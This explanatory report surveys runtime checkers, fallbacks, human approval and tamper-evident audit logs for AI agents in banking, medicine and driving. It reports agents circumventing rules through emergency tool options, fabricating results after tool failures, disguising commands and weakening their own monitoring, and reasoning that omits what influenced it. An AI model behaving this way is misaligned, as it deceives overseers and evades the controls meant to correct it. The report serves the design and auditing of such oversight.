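The averages include large differences between models. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Agents rarely broke the rule because they hadn't seen it. In 98.3% of violations under these conditions, across all models, it had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these violations, the agent had usually written the rule down itself. Agents most often got around the rule by using an emergency option in the tool that was meant for other situations. A bank that checks the normal payment function but not its emergency override would therefore miss many of these violations. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

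Agents follow financial rules somewhat more often on average. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), eight models made decisions about trades, wages, prices and advice in 828 cases. Depending on the model, 8.5% to 40.6% of actions violated a constraint. GLM-5 had the lowest rate, followed by GPT-5.4 at 10.7%, and a small, old model had the highest rate.

One test capped how much of a risky asset an agent could hold. All eight models obeyed the cap when the user asked them to exceed it. When the agent was given only a target for returns and nobody mentioned exceeding the cap, two of the models broke it in 92% and 94% of cases. A bank that tests its agent only with improper requests would miss this failure. Exact code is ideal for enforcing the cap, because the layer needs only the current holding, the proposed trade and the limit.

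In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) also tested proprietary models, on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts, and most leading models did so in fewer than 25%. Many agents failed because they left out something the handbook required, which a checker could not have blocked. But in one task, the handbook forbade sending an insurer a request based on a laboratory result more than six months old, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file. The result was one day too old, so a checker that compared the two dates would have blocked the request. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing such hard limits outside the model.

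Scores like these go out of date quickly. The best result on the handbook tasks had been 21.9% only a month earlier. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covered 12 leading models of its time and is now mainly of historical interest, although it found that newer generations were not always safer. All these benchmarks concentrate on difficult cases, and some make it impossible to finish the task legally. A bank therefore can't use them to estimate how many violations to expect among its ordinary payments, where most requests conflict with no rule.

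### When violations are rare

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them break a rule. A checker with 71% recall, the lower of the two figures for o1's robot rules, blocks 71 violations and misses 29. If it also blocks 1% of the 99,900 permitted actions by mistake, that adds 999 false blocks. Of its 1,070 blocks, only 71, or about 7%, are correct.

The general formula for the share of correct alarms is

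precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of actions that break the rule, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of permitted actions that the checker stops. When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless *f* is tiny too.

| Checker | Violations missed | False blocks | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% recall, stops 1% of permitted actions | 29 | 999 | 7% |
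| 100% recall, stops 1% of permitted actions | 0 | 999 | 9% |
| 71% recall, stops 0.1% of permitted actions | 29 | about 100 | 42% |

Catching every violation barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting false blocks tenfold raises it sixfold. The missed violations may still matter more. Missing 29 wrong doses is worse than causing 999 short delays, but missing 29 slightly oversized refunds probably is not.

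A checker's alarms are more often correct when violations are common. In Wu and Gong's test, where half the cases were violations, 98% of Sentinel's alarms were correct. If only one action in 1,000 broke a rule, and Sentinel still caught 88% of violations and wrongly blocked 1.7% of permitted actions, about 5% of its alarms would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because the permitted actions in that test were deliberately close to forbidden ones. Still, a buyer should ask a vendor for the false-block rate on ordinary work and not rely only on precision from a balanced test.

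A person reviewing 1,070 alarms at two minutes each would need almost 36 hours, and might reasonably start to assume that each new alarm is false. Some checkers raise false alarms even more often. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

Exact rules avoid much of this problem. A check that compares an amount with a limit makes almost no errors if the amount is correct, so its false-block rate can be close to zero even over millions of payments. The bank's 50-dollar rule will still hold many harmless payments to new payees, and those customers will have to wait. The checker is applying the rule correctly in these cases, so the bank has to change the rule to reduce the number of holds.

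### When the checker lacks a fact

Even an exact rule can fail if the layer doesn't receive the facts needed to apply it. Suppose the rule permits an action in one situation and forbids it in another, but the checker receives the same information in both. It has to respond the same way each time, so it will either allow the forbidden action or block the permitted one. A larger model or a cleverer rule can't help, because neither supplies the missing information. For example, a checker that receives only the amount and a valid payee number can't distinguish between the transfers to the two Bobs.

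Wu and Gong measured how much this matters. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. One of the three files, named "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only personnel staff and managers may read, which the personnel department had left there temporarily. Neither the folder nor the file shows the restriction, so the agent shares all three files.

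The benchmark has 60 such cases and 60 permitted ones. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the hidden rule in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. These rates reflect missing information more than bad judgement, and the instructions also told the agents to be fast and not ask unnecessary questions. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, but not the facts about particular files and people, the overall violation rate fell from 95% to 41%. A simple checker that searched the visible content for sensitive words and figures caught 40% of the violations, while Sentinel, which had the company's records, caught 88%.

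Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel would make no errors if its records were complete and its conditions expressed the policy perfectly. Both requirements are hard to meet. In their test the records were complete, but Sentinel still missed 37 violations, 24 of them because its conditions did not cover an unusual case. In a real company, records are also out of date or spread over several systems. Enforcing a limit on a firm's total trading requires a running total, which no single order contains. A driving rule that starts with "red light detected" does nothing if the cameras miss the light.

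Asking someone about a missing fact helps only if that person knows it. The bank's customer knows which Bob they meant, but the user who wanted to share the onboarding folder did not know it contained a restricted file. If the layer had asked "Share these three files with David Liu?", the user would probably have said yes. Someone in the personnel department could have given the right answer.

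## What to do when an action is refused

Refusing an action has consequences, so designers have to plan a fallback. When a bank holds a payment, the customer can still send it an hour later. Other refusals do more harm. A car keeps moving after the layer rejects a maneuver, and a patient whose refill it blocks still runs out of tablets. The fallback should lead to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain with acceptably low risk.

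Refusing every doubtful action blocks useful work even when nobody is in danger. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models behind a checker that let them read a customer's records but not change anything. The checker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tests, it blocked even patient registration. In telecom, where ordinary tasks seldom require a change, it did not reduce task completion.

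### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have worked on fallbacks for decades, and one of their main designs is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems. It pairs a complex controller, which does the job well but which nobody can prove safe, with a safety controller that engineers can verify but that does very little, often only stopping the machine. A monitor decides which controller is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

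The monitor has to switch to the safety controller before the system breaks a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller can keep every later state recoverable from there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

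Write *x* for the current state and *R* for the set of recoverable states. The complex controller proposes the command *u_c*, the safety controller would give *u_b*, and *F(x, u)* is the state one time step after command *u*. The monitor then applies

*u* = *u_c* if *F(x, u_c)* ∈ *R*, and *u* = *u_b* otherwise.

A system that starts in *R* stays there, because a proposal passes only if it leads to a state in *R*, and the safety controller by definition keeps the system in *R*.

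Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its safety controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes *v*²/2*b* = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and each time the complex controller proposes to hold the speed, which would bring the car 2 metres closer. The monitor allows this at 45 metres and again at 43, because the car would still have more than 40 metres in which to stop. At 41 metres, holding the speed would leave only 39, so the monitor rejects the proposal. The safety controller brakes immediately, and the car stops one metre short of the lorry.

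*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The monitor never needs to examine how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complicated controller therefore does not make the safety proof harder.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, in which the complex controller is the human pilot. The system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

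The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a take-over was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Engineers have also used Simplex designs for lane keeping, spacecraft and drones.

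### What Simplex assumes

Engineers have to know *R* at least approximately. On a wet road the same car might brake at only 4 m/s² and need 50 metres to stop. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure would brake at 41 metres and hit the lorry at about 30 km/h. Engineers can add a safety margin, but then the monitor interrupts good driving more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe this region.

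The backup also has to work. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it does not help if the brakes fail. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's commands during operation instead of verifying the whole backup in advance. In designs of this type, if the backup finds no new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed the check.

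*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether any of this carries over to language-model agents. For a car, the function *F* comes from physics, but nobody has an equation for what happens after an agent emails a customer. The idea transfers better where a few numbers describe the state, such as a trading position and a loss limit.

### Does each field have a safe state?

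A safe state can involve movement. Hobbs and colleagues mention aircraft that circle and spacecraft that stay in a safe orbit, since neither can simply stop.

A car that stops can still be hit by the traffic behind it. Suppose it stops in a live motorway lane 60 metres beyond a bend, and a lorry comes round the bend at 25 m/s. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry needs 100 metres to stop, so it hits the car. Driving slowly to the hard shoulder would be better, and UN regulations also provide for fallback manoeuvres, but this requires working sensors and steering. If those have failed, stopping in the lane may be the least bad choice. The car therefore needs several fallbacks, ranked in order of preference.

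In medicine, a phone agent might request a refill of the steroid prednisolone for a patient who has taken it for months, and the layer might refuse because a required blood test is missing. By then the patient's body may produce too little of its own steroid hormone, so stopping suddenly can be life-threatening. A safer fallback is usually to supply a few more days at the same dose while a clinician reviews the case. The fallback is harder to choose for a blood thinner, because stopping it raises the risk of a stroke, while continuing it can kill a patient who is already bleeding.

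A trading agent can also get stuck halfway. Suppose it buys $10 million worth of shares and starts to hedge them by selling futures, which are contracts to deliver the shares later at a price fixed now. If the shares fall, the gain on the futures offsets the loss. But a limit on the number of orders stops the agent when it has hedged only half the shares. If the market then falls 4%, the firm loses about $200,000 on the other half. A kill switch that stopped all trading would leave the firm in the same position. A better rule would still let the agent make trades that reduce the firm's total risk, such as finishing the hedge or selling the unhedged shares, though this fails if nobody is willing to trade.

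Driving comes closest to having a default safe state, which is to stop away from traffic, although the car can't always do so. In finance, delaying a payment for a few hours is usually safe, but keeping an unhedged position open that long may not be. Medicine has no default that suits every treatment, so whoever writes each rule has to specify what happens to the patient's treatment until a refusal is resolved.

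The same differences matter when the checker itself breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking actions by default whenever regulation requires guarantees. This suits the payment to Bob, but it could harm a patient whose dose is due, and it doesn't specify what a moving car should do.

### Rollback and actions nobody can undo

When a system can't stop safely, it can sometimes roll back, which means restoring an earlier state, as a database does when it cancels a half-finished change. A bank can roll back a payment that is still in its own queue. Once another bank has paid the money out, the sender's bank can only ask for it back or compensate the customer. Similarly, an agent can't undo an email that someone has already read. Developers can reduce the problem by putting irreversible steps last and delaying them. For example, holding a payment for ten minutes gives the customer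 time to notice that it is going to the wrong person.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback for agents that control robots. Its layer checks each action before it starts and monitors it while it runs. If something goes wrong, the layer can retry, roll the robot back to an earlier safe state or call a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, it stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started, as did two designs that only checked actions in advance. Those two designs never detected problems that arose during an action, such as a person entering the robot's workspace, so they carried on in every such case. The full layer carried on in 22.2% of them. The full layer recovered from 90.7% of failures, but rollback succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions have no earlier state to return to.

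These results depend heavily on the simulation. Qin and colleagues set the layer's probability of noticing a violation, which averaged 0.6. The 61.3% of violations it noticed therefore tells us little about how well real sensors would do. The layer noticed people nearby only 24.8% of the time, mainly because most of the simulated settings ignored that signal. The simulation also generated human approvals at random, so the test shows that the layer waits for approval, but not whether a person would make the right decision.

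### Does human approval make an agent safe?

Human approval is meant to stop bad actions by having a sensible person review every risky action before it takes effect and reject the bad ones. This works only if the person has time to decide, sees the relevant facts, gets few enough requests to consider each one properly, and is willing to disagree with the machine.

Drivers often lack the time to respond. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres while its passenger spends three seconds working out what is happening. During the F-16's dive, the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the unconscious student three times to recover. The automatic system took over at about the time of the third call. A bank customer or a clinician usually has longer, if waiting is safe, but the facts can change before they answer. Sankar and colleagues therefore tie each approval to one exact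 action and to the state of the records at that moment. The agent can use the approval only once, and has to ask again if it changes the payee.

The information a reviewer sees matters as much as the time they have to review it. A customer who sees "Send 100 dollars to Bob?" will probably agree even if the agent has chosen the wrong Bob. Showing the payee's full name and noting that the customer has never paid this person would make the mistake much easier to notice. Kaptein and colleagues also argue, without measuring either effect, that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval request through steps that each look harmless, and that a reviewer with too much to read and too little time may approve everything.

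Whether human approval is practical depends on the number of requests. The phone agents at UC San Diego Health handle roughly 38,000 calls a week and save about 630 staff hours. If staff spent two minutes approving one request per call, approvals would take about 1,270 hours, twice what the agents save. Reviewing one call in twenty would take about 63 hours.

Even a reviewer with enough time and information may rely too much on a machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced,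 accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but inserted errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with correct advice. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI, so training alone did not prevent the problem.

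Human approval works best when decisions are infrequent and can wait, and when the reviewer has information the layer lacks, such as which Bob the customer meant. It is much weaker as a general check on an agent that is usually right, because reviewers get used to agreeing. A bank can measure this by occasionally inserting requests that should fail and counting how many its staff reject.

### What agents do after a refusal

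The agent also receives the refusal, usually as text, and has to decide what to do next. It may correct the action, repeat it, look for another way to do the task or give up. If there is no permitted way, the agent should report that it couldn't finish. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does not count an agent as having stopped properly if it works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete.

In customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, a checker blocked agents' calls when they broke a rule. Agents completed more of the refused actions when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With these explanations, they later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% (34 of 620) when they learned only that the call had not gone through. There were also fewer blocked calls with explanations, 719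 compared with 983. Both completion rates are low partly because some of the refused actions should never happen. The agents succeeded at 72.7% of tasks without the checker, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations.

Software can sometimes find the correction. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, and a search program found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of them. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown.

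Some agents invent a result when a tool fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with planted tool faults. After a "permission denied" error, the agents reported the failure in 78.1% of runs, found the right answer in 6.6% and made something up in 15.3%. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error, they made something up in 38.3% of runs. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. A layer that withholds part of a customer's records should therefore explicitly notify the agent that the data is incomplete.

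Newer models don't necessarily respond better to refusals. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents were asked questions that the search tool had no answer to. When the tool refused and explained why, three of the agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for these two models, raising the figure to 17.3%.

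A tool's refusal doesn't stop an agent that can do the task without the tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an agent that converted units from memory, without calling any tool, and did very well on the task. Answering from memory is harmless for unit conversions but not for a patient's latest blood result. Another agent in the same tests recognised that retrying was pointless and retried anyway.

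Retrying is especially risky when a call times out, because the agent doesn't know whether the action went through. If the transfer to Bob times out, a second attempt may pay him twice, while giving up may leave him unpaid. Many payment systems accept an idempotency key, a code that marks repeated requests as the same one so that the bank pays only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the extra key was called an "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose the right key every time.

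Sankar and colleagues use a checker, rather than the model, to decide whether an action can be retried. The checker records each permitted call before the call runs, and it blocks a second attempt at a single-use action while the outcome of the first is unknown.

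## Records that an auditor can rely on

A bank's agent checks a payment record today to avoid paying Bob twice, and the bank may need the same record next year to settle a dispute about the first payment. By then the bank may have changed the rule, the model and the staff, and the person investigating the dispute may not trust the bank.

A system is auditable if an independent outsider can use its records to reconstruct what happened and check whether the layer applied the right rule correctly. Logging only records events, and a log of ten million tool calls is little help if it doesn't show which version of the rule was in force. An explanation of why something happened can be convincing but wrong. Reproducibility means that the same inputs give the same result. Language models often lack it, but a deterministic checker can have it, so an auditor can replay the layer's decision even when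 nobody can replay the agent's.

### What the record has to contain

Suppose the agent proposes to send 100 dollars to the wrong Bob, the layer holds the payment under the 50-dollar rule, and the customer rejects it. An auditor would need the following:

| Part of the record | Entry for this payment | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Proposed at 14:02:07 on 3 November, rejected at 14:03:40 | Which rule and which account data applied |
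| Inputs seen | The customer's request, a payee list with two Bobs, and the ledger's answer that the customer had never paid this payee | Whether the agent or the layer had the facts it needed |
| Proposed action | Transfer 100 dollars to payee 4471 | Which Bob the agent chose |
| Rule and version | New-payee rule, version 3 | Whether the hold was correct on that day |
| Result | Held, then refused, and the payment system confirms that it sent nothing | Whether the refusal actually stopped the money |
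| Approver | The customer, who saw the payee's full name and chose "no" | Who decided, and on what information |
| Model and configuration | Model version, system prompt version and list of tools | Whether a later change caused or fixed the problem |

The record has to include the ledger's original answer. If the customer pays this colleague for lunch in December, an auditor who queries the ledger in March will find an earlier payment and conclude that the layer held the transfer for no reason. With the saved answer, the auditor can rerun version 3 of the rule and get the same hold.

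The payment system's confirmation matters because a refused payment may still go through. In the LangChain example, a held payment could run even after the reviewer had rejected it. A record that ended with the customer's "no" would then be accurate, but it would badly mislead an auditor about whether the payment was made.

A bank that keeps full records only of refusals will have too little evidence about missed violations, because each of those is a payment that the layer allowed. The layer also has to write its entry before it releases an action and add the result afterwards. If it wrote only afterwards, a crash between the payment and the entry would leave the payment with no record.

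### Making tampering detectable

A bank that has made an expensive mistake has a motive to edit its records. Cryptographic hashes can make such edits detectable, though they can't prevent them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the input gives a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

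Aegis, the checker that Yuan and colleagues built, uses SHA-256 to link its records in a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the entry's own data and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(dₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

where *dₙ* is the data in entry *n* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Starting from 7, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the first payment from 100 dollars to 10 and recalculates everything.

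| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31 × 7 + 100 = 317 | 317 | 227 |
| 2 | 40 | 31 × 317 + 40 = 9,867 | 867 | 077 |
| 3 | 75 | 31 × 867 + 75 = 26,952 | 952 | 462 |

If a forger changes only the payment, the auditor recalculates the first hash, gets 227 instead of the stored 317, and knows that something is wrong. But a forger who also replaces all three hashes makes the chain consistent again, so an auditor who has only the bank's copy will not detect the change.

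The bank therefore has to regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as its audit firm. If that firm has 952 on file and the bank's chain now ends in 462, someone has altered the records. The comparison also reveals whether a forger has deleted the last entry, because the shorter chain, though still valid, ends in 867 instead of 952. The audit firm can make these checks without seeing the payments.

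The toy function would not stop a forger, who could also change the third payment from 75 to 565 dollars so that the chain still ends in 952. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute entry is far beyond what any computer can do.

Aegis also signs each record with the agent's own secret key, so an outsider can check who produced it. This stops a forger who lacks the key, but the outside party is still needed because anyone who holds the key can sign a rewritten chain. Yuan and colleagues did not test how well the audit trail would withstand a determined insider.

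The timing of the handover also matters. If the bank sends its hash every midnight, it can still rewrite the record of a 9 a.m. payment until midnight that day.

### What a hash chain does not prove

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the entries since the outside party received the hash, but the entries may have been false from the start. If an agent disguises its commands, as some of OpenAI's did, a hash chain will preserve the false record, and an auditor may trust it more because the hashes match.

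The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. A payment that bypasses the layer leaves no gap in the chain and no missing number. The bank can find it only by comparing the chain with a separate source. If the payment system shows 10,004 transfers in a day and the layer has entries for 10,000, four payments bypassed the layer.

Both problems are much smaller if the agent can't write to the record or switch off whatever produces it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep records outside an agent's reach. In the bank's case, the layer and the payment system write the entries, on machines for which the agent has no credentials.

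### Is the agent's written reasoning evidence?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The record of the failed transfer might contain the sentence "Bob is the user's son, so I will use payee 4471", but that sentence may not fully explain why the agent chose that payee.

The sentence is evidence of what the model wrote, and it may point to a real mistake. It is harder to establish whether the sentence caused the payment. A model's written reasoning becomes part of the input for its next output, so it can affect the action. But the choice may also depend on something the model never wrote down, such as payee 4471 being first in the list.

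To test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer, researchers can introduce an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the written reasoning should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

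Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that they had to work through before they could use them. The models' written reasoning nearly always revealed these hints. So an auditor can put more trust in reasoning that the model needed to reach its answer, such as a long calculation, than in a one-line justification for an easy choice, such as picking one of two Bobs.

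Written reasoning is better evidence of what information an agent had than of why it acted. If an agent wrote a rule down before breaking it, as many did in Lee and colleagues' tests, it can't have missed the rule. A model may also write less candid reasoning when it expects an inspection, as the OpenAI agents' disguised commands suggest.

Yuan and colleagues propose, as future work, checking an agent's reasoning against its actual tool call. This could catch a model that writes that it will pay the son and then uses the colleague's number, but it would miss cases where the reasoning and the call agree and something else caused both.

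The auditor doesn't need any of this to explain the refusal itself. The layer held the payment because the amount was over 50 dollars and the payee was new, and those two facts fully determine the result. The agent's reasoning matters when the bank wants to know why the agent proposed the payment. Some vendors provide only a summary of that reasoning, and summarizing it can introduce further errors.

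### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to build automatic logging into every high-risk system. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

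These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish the standards companies are supposed to follow.

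Even then, these duties probably wouldn't apply to the agent that pays Bob. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers judging whether someone is creditworthy, but it exempts fraud detection and doesn't mention making payments. Banks must follow separate financial record-keeping rules in any case.

Six months is a short retention period for systems that do qualify, because a customer who discovers a wrong credit decision after eight months could find that the lender has lawfully deleted the log. The Act also sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For lenders, the Act lists only the purposes a log must serve, so they have to work out for themselves what to record.

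Technical standards should fill in the details. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft that Europe's standards bodies circulated in May (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), covers logging for AI systems in any sector. It includes sections on storing, retaining and protecting logs and on privacy, and it treats the choice of events to log as something to reassess continually. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, for example in sensor values or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. An auditor needs records of both, because either a new model or new customers could explain why an agent begins to make mistakes.

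The draft relies on a second standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which defines common logging capabilities and a shared structure for the information, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. A shared structure would let an auditor use the same software to read records from several vendors.

In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That date would leave companies about six months to adapt before the first duties apply, and less if the work runs late. The EU published a reference to its first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026, but Ingenieros.es reports that this standard concerns quality management.

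### Data protection and the cost of storage

A complete audit record is also a detailed file on the people an agent deals with. For a hospital's phone agent, it could amount to a second copy of many patients' medical histories. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it, but an auditor would like the full record kept. Microsoft leaves tool arguments out of its traces by default, which favours privacy over a complete record.

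Deleting one entry from a hash chain breaks every link after it, so hash chains seem to make the conflict worse. The usual solution is to store the personal details separately and put only their hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the details, and the chain can still be verified.

A plain hash is not enough for this, because an eight-digit payee number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match. The bank should therefore add a long random number to the details before hashing them, keep that number with the details, and delete both together. After the deletion, an auditor can confirm that an entry existed at a certain time but not what was in it, so the bank shouldn't delete anything while a customer can still bring a claim.

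Storage costs depend on the field. If each of 10,000 daily payments produces 200 kilobytes of text, the bank collects 2 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. A car whose sensors produce 100 megabytes a second would generate 3.6 terabytes in ten hours, so vehicle data recorders keep only selected events or the moments around a crash. For text-based agents, storage is cheap enough that privacy is a much better reason than cost to record less.

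### Who remains responsible

In a call for evidence on AI agents, open from 8 October to 20 November 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked companies how they keep such records. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests. They cover tamper-evident records that show which agent took each action, audit trails of what an agent did and with whose data, and logs that help decisions made in several stages comply with the law. The call creates no binding duties (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the answers will inform a statutory code that the ICO takes into account when it enforces the law.

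Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said the same day that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO had by then asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests and deployments, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. In January it had written that agents are not legal entities, and that organisations stay responsible for how they use personal information even if they try to blame an agent for errors.

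A bank whose agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person can't answer a complaint by blaming the agent. The record can still help show where the mistake arose, which matters if the bank wants to recover its losses from a supplier. But a bank that rents its model may not know when the supplier changed it or what reasoning the model produced. The ICO is asking what developers should tell the companies that deploy their agents so that each side's role is clear. Until that is settled, a bank has to secure the model's version history and access to its logs in its contract with the supplier.

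## What certification can and cannot show

Audit records help a bank after something has gone wrong. Before the bank connects an agent to its payment system, it also wants someone other than the supplier to assess the agent, and suppliers offer certificates for this purpose. A certificate's value depends on what its issuer examined, because "certification" can mean four different judgments.

### Four things called certification

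| Kind | Who judges | On what evidence | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a product, such as a medical device | A regulator, an authorised independent assessor or sometimes the maker | Tests of the product and its technical documents | The maker may sell this version for the stated use |
| Audit of a management system | An audit firm | Written procedures, interviews and samples of records | The organisation has a process for handling risks and follows it |
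| Acceptance of a safety case | A regulator or independent reviewer | The developer's structured argument and the evidence behind it | The reviewer finds the argument convincing for the stated use |
| Licensing of a practitioner, such as a doctor | A licensing board | Education, exams and supervised practice | The person may practise until the board withdraws the licence |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. When the supplier of a payment agent seeks certification, the auditor checks whether the supplier looks for errors, such as choosing the wrong payee, and deals with them, but does not test the payments. The supplier can therefore hold a certificate while its agent keeps making those errors. Buyers can easily mistake a management-system audit like this for approval of the product.

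Language models now pass professional exams, but that is not enough reason to license agents as boards license doctors. An exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor needs to know. It works because people who can answer the hard questions can nearly always do the easy things it leaves out, and this is much less reliable for a model. A licence also gives its holder something to lose. If a board suspended an agent's licence, the company behind it would bear the penalty, so the board might as well license the company.

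### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of that claim, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. New UN rules for automated driving require a safety case.

For the bank's layer, the main claim might be that the agent can't send more than 50 dollars to a new payee unless the customer confirms the payment. This could fail only if a payment bypassed the layer, or if the layer had the wrong facts, misapplied the rule to the right facts, or held the payment and then released it without a confirmation. The bank has to rule out each of these.

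| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
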